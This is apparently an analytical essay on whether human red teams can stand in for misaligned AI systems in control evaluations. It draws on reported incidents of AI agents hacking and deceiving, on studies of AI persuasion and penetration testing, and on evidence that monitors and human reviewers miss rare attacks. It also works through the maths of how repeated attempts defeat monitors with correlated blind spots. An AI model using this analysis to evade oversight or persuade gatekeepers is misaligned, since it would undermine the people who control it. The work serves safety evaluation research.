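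Observers disagree about what the incident means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks the agents found unintended shortcuts, as machine-learning systems have long done, and that talk of an AI "going rogue" obscures the decisions people made. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the incident more seriously as a sign of how models behave. Similar conduct has appeared in models from several companies, all of which have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

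Their disagreement is mainly about the cause, but a stand-in has to reproduce only the conduct. Even AISI, which specialises in testing models and designed this test, hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe. Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" given how AISI had set up the test, but he already knew what had happened, whereas a red team has to think of such conduct beforehand.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, offer a way to separate what people can test from what they can't. They break the chance that an AI talks somebody into a harmful decision into steps, which amount roughly to:

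P(AI sways the person) = P(they discuss it) × P(AI tries to persuade) × P(person gives in)

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A boxing game provides evidence only about the third factor, because its rules fix the other two. The Mythos 5 incident is evidence about the second factor, about which we can learn almost nothing from a human player's behaviour.

Levy and colleagues also criticise work on AI control for treating human oversight as scarce but reliable, when an AI might attack the overseers. They showed eight researchers five scenarios in which an AI persuades somebody at an AI company to make a dangerous decision. In one, an engineer approves vulnerable code, and in another, a chief executive relaxes safety standards. The researchers' risk rankings differed so much that nearly every scenario received every rank at least once. Eight people are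 a small sample, but there seems to be no expert consensus to help designers of human role-plays choose which of these attacks to act out.

### When people and models play the same game

Both incidents require guesswork about what a person would have done. A wargame can reduce this guesswork by putting people and models in the same situation. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national-security experts, and had language models of the time simulate the same teams. The models' and experts' responses were broadly similar but differed significantly in individual actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on which model was used and on whether it decided directly or first simulated a discussion among the team's members.

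Those simulated discussions had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players were pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference. Current models are far more capable and might do better on both counts, so these results are mostly of historical interest. But the pattern of broad agreement and different individual moves is awkward for anyone who relies on stand-ins, because a safeguard can fail from one unusual move even if people and models behave alike on average.

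The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* inspired Redwood's picture of 200,000 copies, runs tabletop exercises in which participants play governments and AI companies and somebody plays the AI systems. When one person makes all the AI's decisions, its copies coordinate perfectly, whereas the agents on OpenAI's message board impersonated each other by accident, ignored requests to wait and overwrote each other's work. A single human player therefore probably makes the other side's task harder than it would be against real AIs. But the player also makes it easier in another way, because a person can make only a few decisions an hour and can't pursue dozens of projects at once.

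Exercises like this can give officials practice dealing with an AI whose aims they don't know. They are poor evidence about any particular safeguard, because the participants mostly describe what they do instead of attempting it. The AI's behaviour also depends on one person's idea of an AI, and someone who had read METR's account might play it quite differently from someone whose ideas came from films.

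### Having a model play the attacker

If people are the wrong kind of adversary, the obvious alternative is a model. A model makes the mistakes models make, developers can run many copies at once, and they can repeat the attack whenever they change the safeguard. Evaluators can also turn an incident into a test. After the Mythos 5 episode, AISI built an evaluation for the same sort of behaviour, with a simulated internet in place of the real one. Levy and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive.

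A model told to attack is still role-playing, however. It has to work out what a misaligned AI would do, and much of its information about that comes from the same forecasts and stories that a human red team has read. The agents' misconduct in the July incidents grew out of trying to finish a task, not out of role-play. Evaluators may learn more about such misconduct by giving a model an ordinary but very difficult task, leaving it a chance to cheat and watching what it does. This also provides evidence about whether the model will try. But both incidents began in roughly this way by accident, so evaluators would need much better containment and monitoring than OpenAI and AISI had.

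A model may also hold back. It may refuse openly, as Claude did when somebody offered it the AI's part in an AI-boxing game, and then it's clear that the test didn't happen. A half-hearted attack is harder to recognise, and it could result from scheming or from safety training that makes the model reluctant to do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face but wouldn't email a dataset's owner suggest that such reluctance can be inconsistent. A model like that could attack a company's software with full effort but never try to deceive its staff, and the developers would then overrate the staff's ability to resist.

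Evaluators can plant a fault to check whether a model is holding back, as they can with a human team. If the model fails at an attack no harder than legitimate work it does well, it may be holding back. But a capable model might recognise the planted fault as a test and exploit it while ignoring others. People remain useful because they can attack the same system and show that a breach was possible.

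Copies of one model may also have the same few ideas. On OpenAI's message board, two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Agents often understood each other's very terse messages at once, which METR thinks may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If copies think this much alike, a developer who runs a thousand of them separately may get far fewer than a thousand different attacks. The developer may also miss what the copies would do if they could share their results. METR believes that the group on the message board reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably couldn't have reached.

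Sometimes the right model isn't available. The best stand-in for the Hugging Face attacker would be the research model that carried out most of the attack, but OpenAI has locked that model away. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. Developers could then test a repaired safeguard against the system that got past the old one, which would be a better match than any person, at least for that kind of attack.

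Using people and models together would also let developers test whether the two differ in kind. Suppose that two human teams search the same system separately and each finds 50 faults, 20 of which are on both lists. A model also finds 50 faults but shares only five with each team. If it was really trying, the model would be about as productive as the people but looking in different places. Developers would then have good reason to distrust a safeguard that only people had attacked. If the model instead shared about 20 faults with each team, people would be a better stand-in for it than this view implies, at least for finding faults in that sort of system.

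## Are skilled people still as capable as the AI systems they play?

A human red team's results are an upper bound on what the AI could do only if the people are at least as capable as the AI, and a lower bound only if they are no more capable. Which of the two is more capable depends on the skill, and for some skills the answer has changed within the past year. The same person may be too weak to stand in for an AI that argues with a gatekeeper but too strong to stand in for one that hides from a monitor.

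### Persuasion

The best comparison of people and AI covers persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a language model without being told which, and then rated the position again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in participants' ratings with the change among people who had chatted with a model about something neutral.

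They went to some lengths to give the human side a chance:

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | Four days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
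| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | £30 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, about eight paid hours of research, about five practice conversations, and the choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £10 per conversation | About eight more hours, spent with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

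The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation.

The last two rows make coaching look less useful than it was, because they use different estimates of the AI's effect. The 4.6-point lead comes from comparing the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments. Against the AI in their own experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. Even so, the debaters themselves improved by only about one point, which could be chance.

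Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AI's. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, shifted people by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. So an organiser probably can't hire a stand-in who is as persuasive as a current model in a short text chat.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI had written 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers made one version of the AI write messages of roughly human length at roughly human speed. Its lead over the coached debaters was then 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

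So the important difference was how much each side could say. The limit cut the AI from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12, and across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people's views shifted. The number of accurate claims correlated less closely. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds a little or whether making more claims raises the chance that one of them is persuasive. But they found no sign that the AI had a special skill with language that people lack.

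A coached person is a reasonable stand-in for an AI that can send a gatekeeper only short, slow messages, so a developer who imposes such limits on the real system can learn more from a human test. If the real system won't have these limits, organisers could try to speed the person up. People in the experiments couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A boxing game could allow both, or let several people write for one player.

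A longer game also helps the person catch up. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation (6.5 replies of 294 words), while the coached debaters wrote about 280. At the debaters' pace, a person would need about an hour to write 1,900 words, so they could do it within a two-hour boxing game. The AI could write far more in two hours, but the gatekeeper's reading speed would then be the limit.

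It is less clear how much of this carries over to a guarded decision to release a system. Unlike the participants, a gatekeeper knows who is on the other side and what it wants, and has usually promised to refuse. Suppose that a gatekeeper will release the system only if their willingness reaches 90 on a 100-point scale, and that the debater raises it by 8 points and the AI by 13. A gatekeeper who starts at 5 will refuse both, while one who starts at 80 will refuse the debater and give in to the AI. A lead in persuasiveness changes the outcome only for gatekeepers who are already close to giving in, and the experiments provide no evidence about how many are.

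The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger with people who began by disagreeing, as gatekeepers do. Of those who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. But the AI's lead was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue, and gatekeepers know a great deal about the AI they guard.

The fourth experiment measured an action instead of an opinion. Participants talked to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. But giving away a few pence is very different from releasing a dangerous system, because it costs almost nothing and most people approve of it.

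The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This fading does not help where one person can release the AI immediately. It is mildly encouraging for rules that make the gatekeeper wait, although nobody measured how much of the effect remained after one night.

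Levy and colleagues note that nobody has yet systematically studied AI persuasion of the people who control AI systems, and the researchers they surveyed disagreed largely because they had different views of how well it would work. Until someone does, there is reasonable support for treating human performance as a lower bound on AI performance in persuasion by text. If a person can persuade a gatekeeper, a current model probably could too. A gatekeeper's resistance to a person is much weaker evidence that they would resist a model. Wins by people playing the AI in AI-box games look more relevant now than when no machine could hold a conversation.

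### Breaking into computer systems

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) compared the two directly and found people narrowly ahead. Ten professionals looked for security flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The researchers gave the same task to several AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS, and scored the flaws by how serious they were and how hard they were to find and exploit.

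The best of the ten professionals scored 111. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS scored 95, ahead of the other nine professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were valid, while most of the professionals made no invalid reports. Most of the other agents did worse than most of the professionals.

The result depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex, and none when it ran inside a third system. A developer who had tried only the third would have concluded that people were well ahead. This kind of mistake favours the view that a red team's ability is an upper bound on the model's, because poor software makes the model look weaker than it is.

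Scoring people one at a time understates what a red team can do, because a red team is a group. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, and most of these were found by only one or two people each. Ten copies of an agent would also find more flaws than a single copy, but their findings may overlap more than those of ten people.

A contest held a month earlier, in November 2025, had a similar result at the top. The training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 hacking challenges to human-only teams and to teams that used AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one human team solved all 36, while the best team with AI solved 32. However, the best teams with AI were three to four times as fast, and over the whole field, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5%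 of teams, where a good red team would come from, the ratio was only 1.69.

Since then, the evidence has come mostly from models working alone on simulated networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI also warns that models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and complete others easily that people find hard, so such estimates are a rough guide to whether people or models are more capable.

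By December the institute was testing models on a much harder network. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models in the title got through in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The designers had strengthened the network's security and hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

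Thesis9 lists three reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first matters a lot to anyone worried about the public version but hardly at all here, because the safeguards exist to stop customers from misusing the model, and a control evaluation already assumes that the model is trying to attack. The other two matter more. An undefended network is easier for people to attack as well, so a perfect score on one doesn't by itself show that the model is better than a strong human team.

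Still, the agent that came close to the best professional in 2025 ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models have improved enormously since. If that comparison were rerun with GPT-6.2 Astra, people would probably not come out ahead. A human team without AI help is now probably less capable than the strongest models at attacking an undefended network, so the team's failure to break in is poor evidence that such a model would fail.

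### Research judgement

The people in a control evaluation mostly plan attacks for the model to carry out, so their judgement about what to try and what a result means may matter more than their skill at breaking into networks. Researchers have measured a similar kind of judgement in AI research, where they call it taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of research taste that comes after choosing a problem. On each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, a person or a model decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them tried each task, and the best attempt was the standard for the models.

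The main measure is a ratio:

multiplier = (computing time the best expert needed for a given score) / (computing time the model needed for the same score)

If the expert took 40 hours and the model matched the result in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it takes about three and a half months to grow from 1 to 2.3, so the best model probably matched the best expert around the middle of 2026.

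The human experts were better at checking whether a result was due to chance, one skill that matters for red-teaming. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest people first measured how much a result varied from run to run and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An attacker that rarely repeats its experiments could mistake a lucky attempt for a reliable plan.

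In TasteVal, the researchers classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no structural component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. TasteVal is therefore weak evidence about whether humans or models would be first to think of an attack that nobody has described, the case that most worries critics of human red teams.

The tasks also came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of them, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop could be due to chance, since there were so few tasks. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the model, because the human experts always had the score. A red team that can see how often a monitor catches its attacks has a clear score too, and a model would probably make better use of it than people would, but a misaligned AI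 planning its first real attack would not have one.

People seem to be better than models at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. In the best result the paper highlights, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. But the models were scored against the researchers' own preferences, so a model that disagreed for good reasons would have lost marks.

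*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with the work that human research communities went on to do. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching those communities' ideas. Blinded expert reviewers gave the worst ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the mismatch wasn't due to the models finding good directions that people had missed. An unpopular idea can still make a good attack, though, precisely because the defenders consider it foolish.

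Together, these tests suggest dividing red-team work between people and models. A human team is probably weaker than a current model at improving an attack once it has a plan and a way to score attempts, but may still be better at deciding which plans deserve the effort. None of the tests involved attacking a safeguard, so extending their results from research to red-teaming is a guess, though a reasonable one.

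### Acting unnoticed

People were most clearly ahead of AI systems at concealment, at least in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at engineering. METR judged that they would find it very hard to do what its own researcher had done, with modest effort, to Anthropic's monitoring.

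METR also concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small operation without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. METR reached this upper bound on the agents' abilities by testing them and studying the companies' monitoring, so the bound doesn't depend on a red team's failure.

The evidence behind this lead is thin and getting old. It includes one researcher at one company and dates from February and March. METR expected more robust operations of this kind to become substantially more plausible within months. Later progress in hacking is little help in judging how much concealment has improved. AISI says its simulated networks have lacked active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts, so a model could get a perfect score while setting off many of them.

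Real incidents are also weak evidence of how well agents can hide. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly didn't hide from people, but they may not have tried, in which case their behavior doesn't show how well they could. The safest conclusion is that in early 2026 a skilled person was better at concealment than the AI they were playing, and that a developer who wants to rely on this in December should measure it again.

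### When an attack needs several skills

The comparisons come from different months, and a human lead can disappear between the test and the day somebody relies on it.

| Skill | When people and AI were compared | Who did better | What a human team probably does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a stranger by text | October 2025 to May 2026 | AI | Understates the AI |
| The same, with the AI held to human length and speed | Within the same period | Neither | Comes close to the AI, if coached |
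| Breaking into a network | November and December 2025, with AI-only tests up to December 2026 | The best people in 2025 | Understates the strongest models |
| Improving a plan that has a clear score | October 2026 | AI | Understates the AI |
| Choosing what to try | August and November 2026 | People | May overstate the AI |
| Acting unnoticed | February and March 2026 | People | Overstated the AI then; nobody should assume it still does |

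A real breach may require several of these skills at once, so the weakest one can decide whether it succeeds. Suppose an attacker has to break into a system and then avoid notice. A human team with a 60% chance at the first step and a 50% chance at the second succeeds 30% of the time. An AI with a 95% chance of breaking in and a 10% chance of avoiding notice succeeds 9.5% of the time. The human team is more likely to succeed overall (h = 0.3, a = 0.095) even though the AI is far better at breaking in, so the upper-bound reading would hold for the whole attack.

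If the AI's chance of avoiding notice then rises to 40% and nothing else about it changes, its overall chance becomes 38% and the order reverses. A developer who justifies the upper-bound reading by the AI's weakness at one skill should therefore track that skill closely, because a general measure of ability could easily miss the improvement. The argument also works only for safeguards that the AI can't get past without that skill. If a gatekeeper can release the AI without anyone else's approval, for example, the AI has no reason to hide anything.

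Organisers can also let red teams work with AI models. The debaters and the TasteVal experts worked without AI help to keep the comparison with models clean, but a red team has no reason to accept that restriction. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents, so a team without them is no longer typical of the best. On a mixed team, the people could choose the plans and keep the attack hidden while the models did the writing and hacking.

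## Do effort, number of attempts and alertness match a real attempt?

Even if a human red team is exactly as skilled as the AI it plays, an exercise can differ from a real attack in how hard the attackers try, how many attempts they make and how alert the defenders are. Half-hearted attackers and unusually alert defenders both make a safeguard look better than it is, so the team's failure is weaker evidence that an AI would fail. They don't weaken the evidence from a success, because a team that gets through without trying hard, against defenders who are expecting it, would probably get through under real conditions too.

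### Effort

Red team members who work for the developer may lose money if they find a serious flaw, because the finding can delay a launch. For example, a tester who owns $2 million of the company's stock would lose $20,000 if a delay lowered the price by 1%, and a $5,000 bonus for finding the flaw wouldn't make up for that. Balesni and colleagues suggest giving the red team no stock options, tying part of its pay to the flaws it finds, and including outside parties such as government AI safety institutes. They also want a company culture that encourages people to report flaws even when this is costly. They consider getting the incentives right an open problem.

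Paying for flaws works only if the payments reflect how serious the flaws are. Suppose a tester has time either to find ten minor flaws that pay $1,000 each or to look for one serious flaw with a 30% chance of finding it. A tester who cared only about money would look for the serious flaw only if it paid more than $33,000. Somebody also has to decide which flaws are serious, and that person may want a quick launch too. Outsiders have no stock to protect, but they usually depend on the company for access and may hope to be invited back.

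The blue team's incentives also affect the test. Balesni and colleagues suggest rewarding the blue team for beating the red team in fewer rounds, which encourages thorough designs. But the blue team may also object to attacks as unfair, so the reward gives it a reason to object to good ones. They also suggest that the blue team own company stock so that it cares about the company's long-term interests, although they don't want the red team to own any. A third suggestion, to base a bonus on how many incidents occur over the following years, seems better because launching early doesn't increase the bonus.

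A well-paid team can still miss a flaw if its instructions tell it to look for something else. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions asked for any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Instructions for people often listed things the testers must not do, whereas instructions for AI attackers often told them that no ethical constraints applied. A human team may therefore fail because it followed rules that a misaligned AI would ignore.

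The researchers measured the effect of wording by rewriting instructions from five exercises that had used human testers, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker then followed each of the 45 versions against five models. No people took part, so the results are only indirect evidence about human testers. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, though other differences between the five originals may explain part of that gap. More detail didn't have a consistent effect. As the instructions named a more specific physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5%, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions had the highest success rate.

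The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of model to attack. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed." Their attacks were attempts to get harmful output from a model, but the conclusion also applies to control. If organisers tell a team to get bad code past a monitor and the team fails, that is almost no evidence about whether the team could have talked an engineer into switching the monitor off. A misaligned AI would choose its own route. Organisers could tell the team which outcomes count as a disaster and leave the route open, though the team would then have less time for each route.

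### Number of attempts

A few people might make 20 serious attempts during an exercise, while thousands of copies of an AI could make 10,000. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 2% in 20 attempts and more than 99.99% in 10,000. A red team limited to 20 attempts would almost certainly fail against a safeguard that an equally skilled AI with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly defeat.

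The answer is very different if the company can catch the AI. Suppose that each attempt also carries a 5% chance that the company catches the AI, and that the company then stops every copy for good. Each attempt ends in success (0.1%), in the company catching the AI (5%) or in neither (94.9%). When neither happens, the AI tries again with the same chances as before, so these attempts have no effect on which of the other two comes first. The chance that success comes first is

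0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%

On average, the AI gets only about 20 attempts before one or the other happens, so being able to make 10,000 hardly helps it.

| Chance per attempt that the company catches the AI | AI succeeds within 20 attempts | AI succeeds within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 2% |

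Copies of an AI could far outnumber a human red team, but this matters mainly where failed attempts go unnoticed. A red team should therefore record how many of its failures the defenders noticed. Twenty attempts are far too few to measure a 0.1% chance of success, but they are enough to tell roughly whether defenders notice most failures or almost none.

The calculation also assumes that the company stops every copy. If it stops only the copy it caught, each of the others still has a 2% chance of succeeding before it is caught. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%.

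Real attempts are rarely independent, which can make the AI's chances better or worse than the calculation suggests. Copies of one model may all look for the same flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success if it does and no chance if it doesn't. A single attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success overall, and 20 attempts still have about a 2% chance of at least one success. But 10,000 unnoticed attempts have only a 10% chance, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw doesn't exist. A red team that makes 20 attempts can't tell this situation from the earlier one.

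The AI benefits if the company's chances of catching each attempt aren't independent. Suppose a monitor always recognises 5% of the possible kinds of attack and never recognises the rest. An AI that picks one kind at random and keeps repeating it has a 95% chance of never being noticed, so over 10,000 attempts its chance of success is about 95%, instead of the 2% it would be if the chances were independent. The average catch rate is 5% in both cases. A red team could check for this by repeating unnoticed attempts to see whether they stay unnoticed. Attempts can also improve over time, as they could for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents shared their results.

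### Alertness

A company often relies on a person to notice a failed attempt, and that person is likely to be more alert than usual during an exercise, even if they haven't seen the attack plan, as the guards at Y-12 had. Attacks are also common during an exercise and rare in ordinary work, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

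Something similar happens to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a session they knew was a study, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

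The two readings differed in setting as well as in how common cancer was, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. The cause hardly matters for judging a red-team exercise, because an announced exercise usually changes both the setting and how common attacks are. The defenders then do better than they would on an ordinary day.

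AI-box games have the same problem, because the gatekeeper can treat every message as part of an escape attempt. An employee who approves an AI's actions may see thousands of harmless requests for each hostile one. A gatekeeper who resists for two hours has shown they can refuse a known opponent, which is probably easier than recognising a hostile request among harmless ones.

When targets are rare, people don't seem to get worse at telling them from harmless items. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable change in that ability, but people needed more evidence before they would report a target. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, and was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. The true shift for people reviewing an AI is probably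 smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and because the shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which reviewers at work seldom do.

Studies suggest that people reviewing AI work can miss most of what they should catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. In each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

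The exact figures may be unreliable. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and the result supported a product change that Anthropic was making. Differences between testers may also explain part of the decline, since those who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. But the rate would have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on such approvals to stop an attack. At a rate of 13.6%, a hostile agent would usually succeed on its first attempt.

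The automated check that Anthropic was introducing blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Software doesn't get tired or bored, so this problem should affect tests of automated monitors much less than tests of human reviewers. In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, most of which are probably harmless, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A red team that tested reviewers only on whole plans might therefore overestimate how carefully they check single actions.

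*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500. By the three-hundredth approval, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer. An exercise can't measure this effect by sending a fresh reviewer a handful of requests. It would have to send hundreds of harmless requests before the hostile one.

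Reviewers can also do badly when faults are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would not have helped much. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they checked an agent's work from the standard list of its steps.

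Dissanayake and colleagues also provide some evidence of how quickly alertness fades. When a task followed one in which the agent had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The result still suggests that a company shouldn't count on an exercise to keep its reviewers alert for months afterward. It also suggests that reviewers' performance late in an exercise, after they have seen several attacks, is a poor guide to how they would perform when they haven't seen one recently.

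Adding more reviewers doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of three, five or seven students missed even more. If each of three people is right with probability p and they vote independently, the majority is right with probability

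p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. A company can avoid this by letting any single reviewer block an action, but extra reviewers will still help less than independent ones would, because rarity biases all of them towards approval.

A company could get a more realistic result by planting staged attacks in its reviewers' normal work without announcing them, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. The test would be slow because the attacks have to stay rare. If a reviewer checks 200 actions a day and the company plants one attack per 1,000 actions, testing that reviewer on 60 attacks would take 300 working days. Ten reviewers would face 60 attacks between them in 30 working days.

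Planted attacks may also make reviewers better at their job. Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks to keep human auditors responsive, who may otherwise become less vigilant during long periods without incidents. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screeners afterwards. Warning reviewers that attacks are possible may not work as well. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, people search differently depending on whether their expectations come from experience or from instructions.

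The evidence for planted targets is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. Only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people who labelled blood cells missed fewer cancerous ones when half of the test images with known answers were cancerous, rather than a fifth. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram.

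Planted targets also seem to help only with targets like themselves. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people look for two rare targets, the letters T and O, among similar shapes. When all the planted targets were one letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a follow-up may explain this, as people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often. Recognising a suspicious request is very different from finding a letter, so the result may not carry over. If it does, reviewers who practise on attacks that people invented will get better at noticing those attacks, but may get no better at noticing one that only an AI would try.

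## Can results with human players be projected to stronger systems?

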